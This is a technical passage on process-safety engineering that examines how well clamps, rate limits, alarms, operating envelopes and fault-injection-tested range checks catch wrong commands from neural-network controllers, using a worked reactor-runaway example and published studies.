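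A warmer jacket removes less heat, which brings the two balance points closer together. They merge when the release and removal curves just touch, and at that point the curves have the same slope. The slope of the release curve is $20\,e^{(T-350)/10}$ and that of the removal line is 25, so they touch at $T = 350 + 10\ln 1.25 \approx 352.2$ K. The reaction then releases 250 kW, and the jacket needs to be 10 K colder than the reactor to remove it. The highest jacket temperature that still has a steady state is therefore

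$$T_{c,\max} = 350 + 10\ln\frac{25\cdot 10}{200} - 10 \approx 342.2\ \text{K}.$$

Suppose the network commands a jacket temperature of 344 K. This is near the middle of the permitted range, and the jacket reaches it in four minutes at the permitted rate. But at that jacket temperature, no reactor temperature balances the heat flows, so the reactor heats up until something else stops it.

At first the reactor heats slowly, because the surplus is only 50 kW, enough to warm the contents by 0.15 K per minute. As the reactor warms, the jacket removes more heat, and the heating rate falls to 0.13 K per minute. The rate then climbs again because the heat from the reaction grows exponentially with temperature and starts to increase faster than the jacket's cooling.

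| Minutes after the jacket starts to warm | Reactor temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 K | Jacket leaves 342 K for 344 K |
| 18 | 352.2 K | Heating is at its slowest |
| 55 | 358.9 K | Last chance to recover at the permitted cooling rate |
| 58 | 360 K | High alarm sounds |
| 65 | 364.7 K | Last chance to recover with instant full cooling |
| 70 | 380 K | Vessel becomes dangerous |

The reactor takes nearly an hour to warm by the first 10 K, then about 12 minutes to warm by the next 20 K. *Safe Curing Limits of Thick Composite Shells* finds a similar pattern in resins that give off heat as they harden. When the reaction is very sensitive to temperature, the temperature changes little for a long time and then rises rapidly. Less sensitive reactions heat up more gradually past the critical point, which gives an operator more warning.

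The invented reactor leaves out reactant consumption, which would eventually slow the heating. Semenov's theory makes the same assumption, and according to *A prototype system for the hydrothermal oxidation of feces* it still approximates various real systems well. The normal jacket temperature is also only 0.2 K below the critical value, a much thinner margin than a designer would want. With a wider margin, it would take a larger error to cause a runaway, but the runaway would develop in the same way.

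Real runaways can start during routine work too. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a 1998 explosion at Morton International's dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey. Workers turned on the steam to a reactor, expecting a routine run of six to eight hours. In less than half an hour, the runaway reaction was producing heat faster than the vessel could remove it. Nine employees were injured. No neural network was involved, so the case is evidence about reactors, not learned controllers.

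### The point of no return

Whether the reactor can still be recovered depends on what the controller is allowed to do next. If the jacket could drop to 330 K the instant the alarm sounds at 360 K, it would remove 750 kW of heat, while the reaction releases about 544 kW. The reactor would start to cool at 0.6 K per minute and would be safe. Instant full cooling works up to about 364.7 K, which the reactor reaches seven minutes after the alarm.

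The rate limit lets the network cool the jacket by only 0.5 K per minute, so the jacket needs 28 minutes to go from 344 K to 330 K. If the network starts this cooling the moment the alarm sounds, the reactor still heats up, at 0.43 K per minute at first and then gradually faster. The reactor passes 380 K after about 17 minutes, when the jacket has cooled only to about 336 K. This is the best response the rate limit permits, and it delays the accident by about four minutes.

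The network has to begin full cooling by about 358.9 K, roughly three minutes before the alarm, to save the reactor at the permitted rate. After that point, the state is outside the set of recoverable states $R$. The original move to 344 K did not take the reactor out of $R$, since a correction at any time in the next 50 minutes or so would have worked. The reactor leaves $R$ later, while the network is holding the jacket at 344 K, and a rate limit does not block a command that keeps the temperature setting unchanged.

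The rate limit hinders recovery, as it did with the tank, and a limit that allowed faster cooling than warming would work better. If the network could cool the jacket at 1 K per minute but warm it at only 0.5 K per minute, cooling that started at the alarm would succeed, with the reactor peaking at about 362 K. To set such a limit, engineers need to know which direction is safe, and it isn't always cooling. Rapid cooling can crack a glass-lined vessel, or let unreacted material build up and later react all at once.

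### Why engineers can't simply tighten the limits

A clamp at 342.2 K would have stopped this runaway. But the critical jacket temperature changes with the heat that the reaction releases, which depends on things like feed concentration and the activity of the catalyst. If $H$ is the heat release at 350 K, in kilowatts, the highest jacket temperature with a steady state is

$$T_{c,\max} = 340 + 10\ln\frac{250}{H}.$$

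On a day when $H$ is 150 kW, the critical value is about 345.1 K. A jacket at 344 K removes exactly 150 kW from a reactor at 350 K, so 344 K is the correct command. With a fixed clamp at 342.2 K, the reactor would settle at about 346.4 K, and the reaction would run about 30% slower. If $H$ rises to 220 kW, the critical value falls to 341.3 K and even the usual command of 342 K starts a runaway.

A network trained on days with less heat could easily send 344 K on a day with more, especially if none of its inputs measures the difference. An engineer looking through old records would find that 344 K had worked many times.

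Start-up needs an even wider range, because warming a batch from 330 K requires a jacket hotter than the contents. At 350 K the jacket supplies 500 kW and the reactor warms at about 1.6 K per minute, more than ten times as fast as in the early part of the runaway. By the formula, 350 K is safe as a permanent setting only when $H$ is below about 92 kW. The upper clamp is set that high because the plant needs a hot jacket while the reactor is still cold.

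American law describes limits in much the same form. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for "such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". It also requires written steps for each operating phase, including start-up, normal operation, temporary operation and emergency shutdown. Employers may write limits that depend on one another or on the phase, but a list of separate upper and lower values also meets the wording and is much easier to write and check.

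Changing the limits with the operating state would help. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) recommended that alarm systems adapt to the plant's state by automatically suppressing alarms, changing their limits, or both. InTech's *Applying Alarm Management* (2019) notes that basic alarm design may only partly meet its objectives when a process has states other than normal steady operation. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the main industry guide to alarms, has a section on varying alarm settings by recipe, which suits batch plants that make several products.

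State-based limits would catch many errors that fixed limits miss, but they need a reliable way to tell which state the plant is in. A single limit for "normal operation" would still be the same at 150 kW and 200 kW unless normal operation were split into ranges of heat release. As the states are divided more finely, the limits come closer to being a model of the plant and depend more on the measurements used to select them.

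### How engineers set an alarm limit

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate lists four factors for setting an alarm limit: the plant's dynamics, the shutdown limits, the likely rate of change during an upset, and the time an operator needs to respond and correct the problem. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive likewise says alarm levels should leave operators enough time to carry out a defined response before the condition escalates. Under the American alarm standard ISA-18.2, a review called rationalization determines each alarm's setpoint, consequence and operator action. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes a technical report on how to conduct this review.

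These rules are sensible, and they show that 360 K is too high for the alarm in the invented reactor. The alarm sounds 20 K below the danger point, but the operator needs time to find the cause and the jacket needs time to cool. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) cites a recommended minimum of 20–30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. To leave that long before cooling at the permitted rate stops working, the alarm would have to sound somewhere between 353 and 354.6 K. That is only 3 to 5 K above normal, so ordinary disturbances might set it off often.

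Frequent false alarms are also a risk, because operators stop trusting the alarms. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate considers more than one alarm a minute in steady operation very likely to be unacceptable, and fewer than one every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable. HSE notes that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion.

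Alarm limits are often far from where the guidance would put them. In *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms*, Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks (2016) plotted alarm limits over long records of plant operation. In one unit, at least one variable was in alarm at all times throughout one year. One temperature stayed above its only alarm limit all year, so its alarm could not be triggered again. That limit was meant for an operating mode used only briefly during commissioning. Other limits were so far from normal operation that their alarms never sounded, and Mahoney and colleagues say these often make up 10–30% of a plant's limits. Some are reasonable because operators can do nothing useful until the limit is reached, but most could be moved closer to normal operation to give earlier warning.

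All three authors worked for PPCL, whose graphical method the paper demonstrates, and they don't say how many plants the 10–30% covers. The basic finding is still easy to believe, because people complain about alarms that sound too often, but an alarm that never sounds doesn't appear in any report.

Rate-of-change alarms don't help much on this reactor. One set at 0.5 K per minute would sound at about 360.7 K, almost two minutes after the ordinary high alarm. One set at 0.1 K per minute would catch the runaway almost immediately, but it would also sound throughout every start-up and during many harmless disturbances.

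### Process safety time

Engineers use process safety time to work out how quickly a protection has to act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it, following the standard IEC 61508-2, as the time from a failure in the process or control system to the hazardous event, assuming that the safety function does nothing. If the move to 344 K counts as the failure, the process safety time in the invented reactor is about 70 minutes. The alarm sounds after 58 minutes, which leaves about 12 minutes before the hazardous event.

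Akintoye and Harrow quote a similar definition from the process-industry standard IEC 61511, but for their estimates they start the clock at the alarm:

$$\text{PST} = \frac{PV_{\text{haz}} - PV_{\text{sp}}}{dPV/dt}.$$

Here $PV_{\text{haz}}$ is the value of the process variable at the hazard, $PV_{\text{sp}}$ is its value at the alarm, and $dPV/dt$ is its estimated rate of change over the event. At the alarm, the invented reactor is heating at 0.43 K per minute. At that rate, the formula gives $20/0.43 \approx 46$ minutes, but the reactor reaches 380 K in under 13 because the formula assumes a constant rate and the heating accelerates. Akintoye and Harrow deal with this by running every scenario in a dynamic simulation after the first estimate.

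Rates from plant history can make the problem worse. Mahoney and colleagues suggest using them to estimate response time when nobody can calculate every fault, but they point out that normal operation gives only a lower bound on how fast a variable can move. If the rate used is too low, the estimated response time will be too long.

The available time also depends on the endpoint. Akintoye and Harrow allow $PV_{\text{haz}}$ to be the point where the hazard "can no longer be reliably prevented", which suits a runaway better. With instant full cooling, that point is 364.7 K, seven minutes after the alarm, but with cooling at the permitted rate it is 358.9 K. This is below the alarm setting, so the available time is negative.

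Their own examples are three simulated faults from the design of a xylene column: a closed refrigerant valve, a closed valve on the column's overhead line, and a stopped feed while a failed level transmitter left an outlet valve wide open. The pressure alarm was set at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure, far below the column's design limit of 5.3 bar. In all three cases, the time from alarm to limit was well below the recommended 20–30 minutes, so they concluded that the alarms could not count as effective safety layers. These were abrupt equipment faults in a conventional plant. A learned controller that drifts slowly might leave more time, but the alarm would also sound later in the sequence of events.

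There is some disagreement about how to turn process safety time into a requirement. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, describes a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, and questions its basis. Applied to the 70 minutes counted from the failure, the rule would allow 35 minutes, but a trip that applies full cooling from 360 K has only seven minutes. PTQ (2025) avoids this problem by counting the time available for an automatic trip from the trip setting to the design limit. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee called the existing definition only partially helpful for this purpose and said the committee was adding a new term, maximum equipment response time.

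An alarm can fail even when the operator has enough time to respond. HSE's *Control systems* puts the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action when needed at 1 in 10, even in a well-designed system, and says exceptional care might lower it to 1 in 100 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore treats an alarm that reduces risk more than tenfold as part of a safety instrumented system, which requires stricter management.

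### Separate ranges form a box

When two variables each have their own upper and lower limits, the allowed combinations form a rectangle. The safe combinations usually form some other shape, so the rectangle either includes unsafe corners or excludes useful parts of the safe region.

In the invented reactor, suppose the heat release $H$ normally varies from 100 to 200 kW. Holding the reactor at 350 K takes a jacket temperature of $350 - H/25$, which runs from 346 K at the lowest heat release to 342 K at the highest. Engineers who take the normal range of each variable separately get a box from 100 to 200 kW and from 342 to 346 K. In the corner where the heat release is 200 kW and the jacket is at 346 K, both values are normal, but the reactor runs away. The reactor has no steady state in about 31% of the box.

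The mismatch can get much worse with more variables. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, but the equivalent ball in ten dimensions fills only about 0.25% of its box. This is only an illustration, because real safe regions aren't balls and some variables hardly interact, but ten separate checks can still accept many combinations at which the plant has never run safely.

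Statisticians measure unusual combinations with a distance that takes correlation into account. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the deviations of two variables from their means, each in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Their squared distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Take a correlation of 0.9, so that the variables almost always rise and fall together, and suppose one is at +2 and the other at −2. Each value is unremarkable alone, because a normally distributed variable is at least that far from its mean about 5% of the time. Together they give

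$$D^2 = \frac{4 + 7.2 + 4}{1 - 0.81} = 80.$$

For two normally distributed variables, 99% of readings have a squared distance $D^2$ below 9.2, so the combination is extremely unusual. Limits at three standard deviations would still pass both values. If both variables were at +2 instead, $D^2$ would be 4.2, well within the ordinary range.

Separate limits are still useful alongside a joint limit. With the same correlation, two variables that are both at +2.9 standard deviations have a squared distance of about 8.9, so they pass the 99% joint limit even though each is outside its own 99% limit. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) derives the conditions under which this can happen. Two readings that are both more than three standard deviations out will exceed a 95% joint limit, whatever the correlation. If the separate limits are set at 1.96 standard deviations, two readings outside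 them are certain to exceed the joint limit only when the correlation is weaker than about 0.28.

Mahoney and colleagues describe two air coolers that work side by side in a real plant. Their outlet temperatures rise and fall together with the weather and the process, but when one fan stops, its cooler's outlet gets hotter than the other's. Engineers had set one alarm just above the highest normal temperature, so it missed fan failures on cool days. They had set the other below the lowest temperature seen after a fan failure, which put it well inside the normal range, and operators came to doubt it. No single limit on either temperature could catch every fan failure without also triggering the alarm in normal operation. Mahoney and colleagues recommend redesigning the alarm around the heat removed or the deviation from the process or outdoor temperature.

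Mahoney and colleagues say that alarm and operating limits are nearly always high and low values on one variable. New systems built for AI still use single-variable alarms. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical process, has 22 of them, and each goes off when its variable crosses a threshold. The paper adds that an agent has to respond to the underlying process condition rather than treat each alarm as a separate objective.

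### Envelopes in many variables

Several groups have tried to replace separate limits on each variable with an operating envelope, a boundary around the combinations of values at which the plant has run successfully. *Regularized Operating Envelope with Interpretability and Implementability Constraints* (2019) simulated two correlated variables and found that learning separate limits for each was not a workable way to find the best operating region.

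*Control of Multi-Variable Processes*, a patent (Brooks, Wilson and Thorpe, 2008), describes a way to set alarm limits from ordinary plant records. Engineers first select past operating points at which all the measurements and product qualities were satisfactory. For every pair of variables, a program draws the smallest convex shape containing all those points. During operation, it uses the current values of the other variables to recalculate each variable's permitted range. An alarm goes off when a value falls outside its range, and the program can calculate changes to the controllable variables that would clear the alarm. The method doesn't need equations for the plant.

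With records of both heat release and jacket temperature, this method would probably have flagged 344 K immediately, because past jacket temperatures at 200 kW would cluster around 342 K, and 344 K would appear only with lower heat release. The warning would come about an hour before the temperature alarm. If the plant doesn't measure or estimate heat release, the envelope contains no variable that separates good days from bad ones.

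*A new method for defining and managing process alarms*, a 2004 paper from the company that owned the patent, reports substantial reductions in false alarms in field trials at two British chemical companies, Ineos Chlor and Mallinckrodt. The abstract doesn't give the number of real faults the method caught or missed, or indicate whether a wrong command caused any of them.

An envelope of past data also measures familiarity rather than safety. A plant may have run close to a dangerous boundary for years without crossing it, and those points would all count as satisfactory. A new product grade may be safe and still set off alarms. Checking variables in pairs can also miss some hazards, because three values can be acceptable two at a time but dangerous together. A neural controller trained on the same records as the envelope will have the same gaps, so the two can agree simply because the records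 don't cover the relevant conditions.

### Slow drifts and late effects

A rate limit doesn't restrict how far a command can move in total. If the jacket command rises at 0.01 K per minute, which is 2% of the permitted rate, it passes the critical 342.2 K in about 23 minutes and reaches 344 K in a little over three hours. Under any positive rate limit, the command can reach any value inside the clamp given enough time. A separate limit on the total change per shift would catch this drift, but it would also block legitimate adjustments as a catalyst ages or the weather changes.

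Commands may be able to cause a runaway without drifting in one direction. *Thermal explosion in oscillating ambient conditions* (Novozhilov, 2016) analyses self-heating materials, such as piles of organic matter, whose surroundings warm and cool in a regular cycle. In some cases, runaway came only after several cycles. A jacket temperature that swings back and forth within its limits could plausibly do the same to a reactor near its critical point, although the paper doesn't study controlled vessels. A check applied to one command at a time could not detect the build-up.

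Alarms alone can't anticipate a drift toward an abnormal state, according to *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity*, an article in the trade journal Process Engineering. A command may take seconds to affect the pressure in a gas line and hours to affect the composition at the bottom of a large column. In the invented reactor, the most informative sign in the first few minutes is that heat release exceeds heat removal by 50 kW, but the temperature has hardly moved.

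Some protections, which HSE calls protective interlocks, do prevent an operator or control system from taking actions that might start a hazard. For example, an interlock might stop the feed valve from opening while the stirrer is off. This is close to what a neural controller needs, but engineers write each interlock for a particular action in particular conditions. To block the 344 K command, somebody would have to foresee the problem and write a rule that relates jacket temperature to heat release.

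The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate suggested a more general approach long ago. It distinguished basic alarms, which monitor single measurements or pieces of equipment, from model-based alarms, which compare measurements with a simulation of the process. It recommended combined or model-based alarms where they would reduce the number of basic alarms or point more directly to the cause.

### What the limits achieve

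Fixed limits are still worth having. Suppose a software fault causes the network to command a jacket temperature of 400 K. If the jacket could follow commands immediately, the reactor would reach the 360 K alarm in a little over two minutes. Clamping the command at 350 K would extend that to about 15 minutes, and adding the rate limit would extend it to about 24.

Those extra 20 minutes or so give operators a chance to notice the error, and an independent trip would have time to act. The limits provide this delay whatever caused the error, and they need no model of the plant or information about the network. They take only a few lines of code, which engineers can test completely.

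How often alarms, clamps and rate limits catch errors has to be measured, but the reactor example shows that they handle large errors best. The clamp cuts off an error of 50 K or more but does nothing about an error of 2 K. A trained network is more likely to make the smaller error, because training usually keeps its output near values that were once correct.

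## How many errors range and rate checks caught in fault-injection experiments

Fault injection measures how often a check catches errors. Engineers inject errors into a running controller, usually one connected to a simulated plant, and count how many the check catches and how many do damage. The usual error is a bit-flip, which changes a 0 in the computer's memory to a 1 or the reverse, as cosmic radiation or an unstable power supply occasionally does. Two detailed studies of range and rate checks came from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden about 25 years ago. Both used conventional controllers, so they provide only indirect evidence about neural networks.

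### Seven signals in an aircraft-arresting system

In *Executable Assertions for Detecting Data Errors in Embedded Control Systems*, Hiller (2000) tested a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks a cable that runs between two drums, and hydraulic pressure brakes the drums. The control program calculates a new pressure setpoint at each of six checkpoints along the runway, and a PID loop moves a valve to hold that pressure. Hiller ran the real control program and simulated the aircraft, cable and drums.

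Hiller judged 7 of the program's 24 signals to be critical: four counters, the pressure setpoint, the measured pressure and the valve command. For a physical signal such as pressure, the check compares each new value $s$ with the previous value $s'$:

$$s_{\min} \le s \le s_{\max}, \qquad -r_{\text{down}} \le s - s' \le r_{\text{up}}.$$

The first condition is a range check, and the second is a rate check. The counters have much tighter rules. For example, the clock has to advance by the same amount every time.

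Hiller flipped each of the 16 bits in each signal and repeated every error with 25 combinations of aircraft mass and speed, for a total of 2,800 runs. The test equipment injected the error again every 20 milliseconds. An error counted as detected if any check raised an alarm within 40 seconds. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft slowed too sharply, the cable pulled too hard, or the aircraft needed 335 metres or more to stop.

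With all seven checks running, Hiller detected 74% of the errors, but the results differed greatly between signals.

| Signal | Errors detected | Failure-causing errors detected | Average time to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four counters | 100% | 100% | 0.02–0.27 s |
| Pressure setpoint | 59.5% | 97.1% | 0.69 s |
| Measured pressure | 54.4% | 100% | 1.05 s |
| Valve command | 4.0% | 100% | 3.38 s |

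The counters raise the average a lot. The checks caught about two in five errors across the three physical signals. Detection was lowest for the valve command, at 4%, or 11% when its own check ran alone. Hiller attributes the difference between those two rates mainly to the system behaving slightly differently from run to run.

The checks did much better on errors that caused a failure, catching 99.6% of them. The published percentages imply roughly 960 failures, of which the checks missed four. All four came from errors in the pressure setpoint, a kind of signal that neural process controllers often set. The perfect score for the valve command is weak evidence that the checks work for that signal, because only about three of its 400 runs failed. The program recalculated the command every 7 milliseconds, so a wrong value was replaced before it could do much harm. A neural network also recalculates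 its command constantly, but if the network itself is wrong, it will keep calculating the wrong value.

Hiller then planted 200 errors at random places in memory and again tested each with 25 aircraft. This time the checks caught only 39% of the errors that caused a failure. They caught 81% of those in the data memory but 14% of those in the stack, the area that holds temporary values and records where the program should continue. Errors in the stack often make the program run the wrong instructions, which a check on values isn't designed to detect. Spreading the errors evenly would have given a figure lower than 39%, because the stack was more than twice as large as the data memory but received only a quarter of the errors.

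Hiller writes the overall chance of detecting an error as

$$P_{\text{detect}} = (P_{\text{em}} + P_{\text{en}}P_{\text{prop}})\,P_{\text{ds}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{em}}$ is the chance that the error is in a monitored signal, $P_{\text{en}}$ the chance that it is somewhere else, $P_{\text{prop}}$ the chance that it spreads from there to a monitored signal, and $P_{\text{ds}}$ the chance that a check catches it in the monitored signal. If a plant monitors a network's command, a wrong command is already in a monitored signal, so the bracket equals 1 and detection depends only on $P_{\text{ds}}$. The 39% is therefore the wrong figure to use for a network. The figures for the valve command and the setpoint fit better, but they apply only to bit-flips.

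### Why small errors pass

According to Hiller, detection rates were low because the limits on a physical signal have to leave room for normal changes in the plant. Errors in the lowest bits, which can look just like sensor noise, are the most likely to pass.

Suppose a valve command is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535 that otherwise holds steady, and a rate check rejects any change of more than 655 per step, about 1% of the range. Flipping bit $b$, counted from 0, changes the value by $2^b$. Flips in the ten lowest bits change it by at most 512, so they pass. Flips in the six highest change it by at least 1,024, so the check catches 6 of the 16 possible single-bit flips, or 37.5%. Halving the limit would catch only one more flip.

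The detection rate of such a check therefore depends mostly on the mix of error sizes. With bit-flips, an error of 0.0015% of the range is as common as one of 50%. A trained network probably makes far fewer very large errors, so this check would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

### An engine controller and a stored value of 69 degrees

In *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions*, Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues (2001) injected one bit-flip per run into the processor of an engine speed controller. A PI controller adjusted the throttle every 15.4 milliseconds for ten seconds, and a program on another computer simulated the engine. The controller already clamped its output to the throttle's physical range of 0 to 70 degrees.

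Of 9,290 bit-flips, 6,863 had no effect on the output, and the processor's built-in mechanisms detected another 1,961. The remaining 466 produced a wrong throttle angle. In 416 of these cases the effect was minor, because the deviation was either tiny or lasted a single step before the angle began to return to normal. The other 50 were severe. In 11 of them, the throttle stayed fully open or fully closed until the end of the run. The clamp could not prevent this, since 0 and 70 degrees are both permitted values. (The definition of "severe" was strict. It included any deviation of more than 0.1 degrees that lasted longer than one step, so some of the 50 might not have mattered to a real engine.)

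Most of the severe cases came from bit-flips in the controller's integral term, a stored number that adds up past errors and carries the total from step to step. Vinter and colleagues added range checks on this term and on the output. Whenever a value was out of range, the program replaced it with the one from the previous step. They planted 2,372 bit-flips in the new version and got 124 wrong outputs, of which 4 were severe, and the throttle never stuck.

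The share of wrong outputs that were severe fell from 10.7% to 3.2%. Wrong outputs remained about as common as before, at roughly 5% of all flips, because restoring an old value usually turned a severe error into a minor one. The improvement is probably real, but four cases are too few for a precise rate.

In one of the surviving cases, the integral term jumped from about 10 degrees to 69. The range check passed it because the permitted range was 0 to 70, and the throttle took about a second to settle again. A rate check would probably have caught this jump. *On the Design of Robust Integrators for Fail-Bounded Control Systems* (Vinter, Johansson and colleagues, 2003), a later study of a similar controller, reports that the integral term could legitimately move by only about 0.9 degrees per step, even if the driver demanded a sudden change of 10,000 rpm. A jump of 59 degrees is about 65 times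 that. But an error that added 0.9 degrees per step would pass the same rate check and raise the term by 59 degrees in about 0.8 seconds.

The 2003 study argues that a controller's stored values generally need more than a range check. Its controller calculated the integral term twice, compared the two results, and restored an earlier value if they differed. Runs in which a wrong command stayed at a limit for two or more steps fell from 15 in 5,063 to none in 4,183, and the method required 20% more code and running time. It works because a bit-flip normally damages only one of the two results. Comparing two copies of the same network with the same inputs would not catch a wrong command that the network itself produces, because both copies would produce it.

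### Errors with a known bound

The 2003 controller was meant to be "fail-bounded", a term that Silva and colleagues introduced in 1998. *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, by Prata, Rela and colleagues, defines a fail-bounded system as one that always gives a correct output, stops, or gives a wrong output whose error stays within a bound set by checks that are certain to run. This is weaker than fail-silence, which requires a system to give a correct output or none, but much better than having no limit on wrong outputs.

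To make sure that the checks run, the program performs each one twice and adds a secret component to a running total after each pass. An output is valid only if it arrives with the correct total, so a fault that makes the program skip a check will normally leave the total wrong. Prata and colleagues tested this on a commercial PID controller for gas-fired pottery furnaces. After injecting almost 50,000 faults, they estimated with 99% confidence that no more than 0.009% escaped. This means that outputs nearly always satisfied the checks, but an output can do so and still be wrong.

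They argue that this is often good enough for control, because feedback corrects a wrong output as it would any outside disturbance, provided that the error is "not too large". The 416 minor cases in the engine study support this argument, but it works best when the controller's next output is correct. The bound may also be too wide to help. For example, a range check on the throttle only limits the error in the angle to 70 degrees, which is the throttle's full travel.

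Even a tight bound on the command may not bound the state of the plant. Suppose a command is too high by a constant amount $\delta$ for a time $t$, and nothing corrects it. In a tank with a fixed outflow, the extra volume is

$$\Delta V = \delta t,$$

so an inflow that is only 1 m³/h too high adds 10 m³ in ten hours. A simple process that settles by itself, with process gain $K$ and time constant $\tau$, behaves better. Its deviation is

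$$\Delta y = K\delta\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}),$$

which never exceeds $K\delta$ in size, so a bound on the command does bound the plant. In a process that runs away, the deviation is instead

$$\Delta y = K\delta\,(e^{t/\tau} - 1),$$

which grows without limit however small $\delta$ is. The invented reactor behaved much like this when its jacket was 2 K too warm.

The same problem arises with setpoints. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which a recovery program proposes new setpoints after a fault, such as a weakening pump. The paper notes that a setpoint can be "numerically valid yet dynamically infeasible".

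The size of a wrong command can also be a poor guide to the harm it does. *On Impact and Tolerance of Data Errors with Varied Duration in Microprocessors* (Askerdal, 2003) analysed a controller that limits wheel slip in a car during braking. Brief errors in the integral term produced smaller commands than errors in another stored value, but disturbed the wheels more. A single threshold on the command would therefore either miss harmful errors or raise alarms for harmless ones.

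Askerdal also compared brief errors with persistent ones. A constant error in the calculated command eventually stopped affecting the wheels because the integral term compensated for it, but a constant error in the integral term never stopped affecting them. By the same reasoning, a small constant error from a network may be harmless if a separate, working loop corrects for it, but not if the network chooses that loop's setpoint.

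### Faults planted in neural controllers

Researchers have recently started to inject faults into neural controllers also. However, no published experiment seems to have done this for a controller in a chemical, energy or water plant and counted how many errors range or rate checks catch. The closest work is on vehicles and robots, and it mostly measures the damage the faults cause.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the network in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The network estimates the lane, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path, and conventional software turns these estimates into steering and speed commands. The researchers flipped two bits in the network's weights and ran the system in a driving simulator. Because the weights stay in memory, the fault, unlike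 most of the flips in the engine controller, affects every later calculation.

Zhao and colleagues tested each method of choosing the bits in 400 runs. Flips in randomly chosen weights caused no accidents. The researchers then searched for the flips that would change the predicted path most and triggered them at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead. These flips caused forward collisions in 24.5% of runs and side collisions in 61%. With the same search but random timing, the rates were 21.5% and 59%, so the choice of bits mattered far more than the timing.

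Neither set of results gives the accident rate of a real car. The search looked for the worst flips among more than 53 billion possible pairs, and 400 random runs without an accident are compatible with a rate of nearly 1%. But the contrast shows how badly random testing can miss a network's dangerous faults. Most of the bits the search selected were sign and exponent bits, which change a weight drastically, so a range check on the network's estimates might have caught some of these faults, but the experiment didn't include one.

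In *EAST*, Tian et al. (2026) tested AI that controls machines by planting faults in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of particular physical systems. They did 1,600 runs with faults, 200 for each fault type, across 12 combinations of a task and a trained controller. For one fault type, 150 of the 200 runs exposed the controller to the intended danger and 85 ended in a safety failure. Each run also had a matching run without the fault and an exact replay, a useful precaution because learned controllers sometimes fail without a planted fault.

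Two other studies looked at damage inside the network. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) simulated a spacecraft guidance network on chips that store each weight as an electrical conductance. Performance fell rapidly as devices failed, and the problems became serious once more than 2–3% were faulty. When the conductances drifted gradually, the network was mostly unaffected at first and then deteriorated quickly. Drift is closer than a bit-flip to the kind of fault that produces a plausible but wrong command, because it can change the output smoothly.

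*Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a simulated drone swarm controlled by a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses. The experiment added internal noise, then silenced 25% of the units, then delayed the signals between them. The drones kept following their targets, but with larger errors. The network represents each quantity across many units, so the result may not apply to an ordinary trained network.

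### From bit-flips to trained errors

Restoring the previous value worked in the engine controller because a bit-flip usually happens only once, so the next calculation was normally correct. A trained network makes the same mistake whenever the same situation returns. A faulty network's next calculation uses almost the same inputs, so it will give almost the same wrong command. In the tank example from the start, restoring the previous inflow would not have helped either, because the mistake was to leave the inflow unchanged.

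Bit-flips also give rate checks an advantage. Hiller's equipment re-injected each error every 20 milliseconds, so a check had up to 2,000 chances in 40 seconds to detect a sudden jump, and one alarm counted as a detection. A network whose error grows smoothly may never produce a jump, so the published detection rates are probably too high for this kind of error, perhaps by a lot.

Unlike random bit-flips, which can occur at any moment, a network's mistakes tend to occur in unfamiliar conditions such as grade changes, when the plant may also have the least margin. In the driving experiments, triggering the chosen flips at dangerous moments raised the share of runs with an unsafe following distance from 31% to 42%.

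Many of a network's small errors will be harmless in a process that settles by itself, so a count of wrong commands alone would overstate the danger.

A better experiment would inject the kinds of errors that training produces. Engineers could, for example, reverse a network's slope over part of its range or add an offset that grows over several hours, and then run the network on a simulated plant. They would have to judge each run by what happened to the plant, as Hiller did, and count how often the first alarm came while the plant was still in a recoverable state. Comparing the network's commands with those of the original network, as Vinter and colleagues compared each run with a fault-free one, would not be enough, because the original may have training errors of its own. The test takes only a short calculation for the invented tank and reactor, but for a real plant it would require a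 reliable simulation of the conditions for which the network had the least data.

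## Checking the controller against mass and energy balances

A balance check uses conservation of mass or energy to test whether the readings and estimates a network acts on can all be true at once, whereas range and rate checks test each number separately. The balance check covers only the network's information about the plant's current state, and a network with correct information can still send a wrong command.

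### The mass balance

Liquid accumulates in a vessel at the rate it flows in minus the rate it flows out. If the density stays constant, volume can stand in for mass, and a program can calculate the residual

$$r = F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}} - \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta t}.$$

$F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ are the measured flows, and $\Delta V$ is the change in liquid volume over a time $\Delta t$, calculated from the level reading. With perfect instruments and no leak, $r$ is zero. The check raises an alarm when $|r|$ exceeds a threshold.

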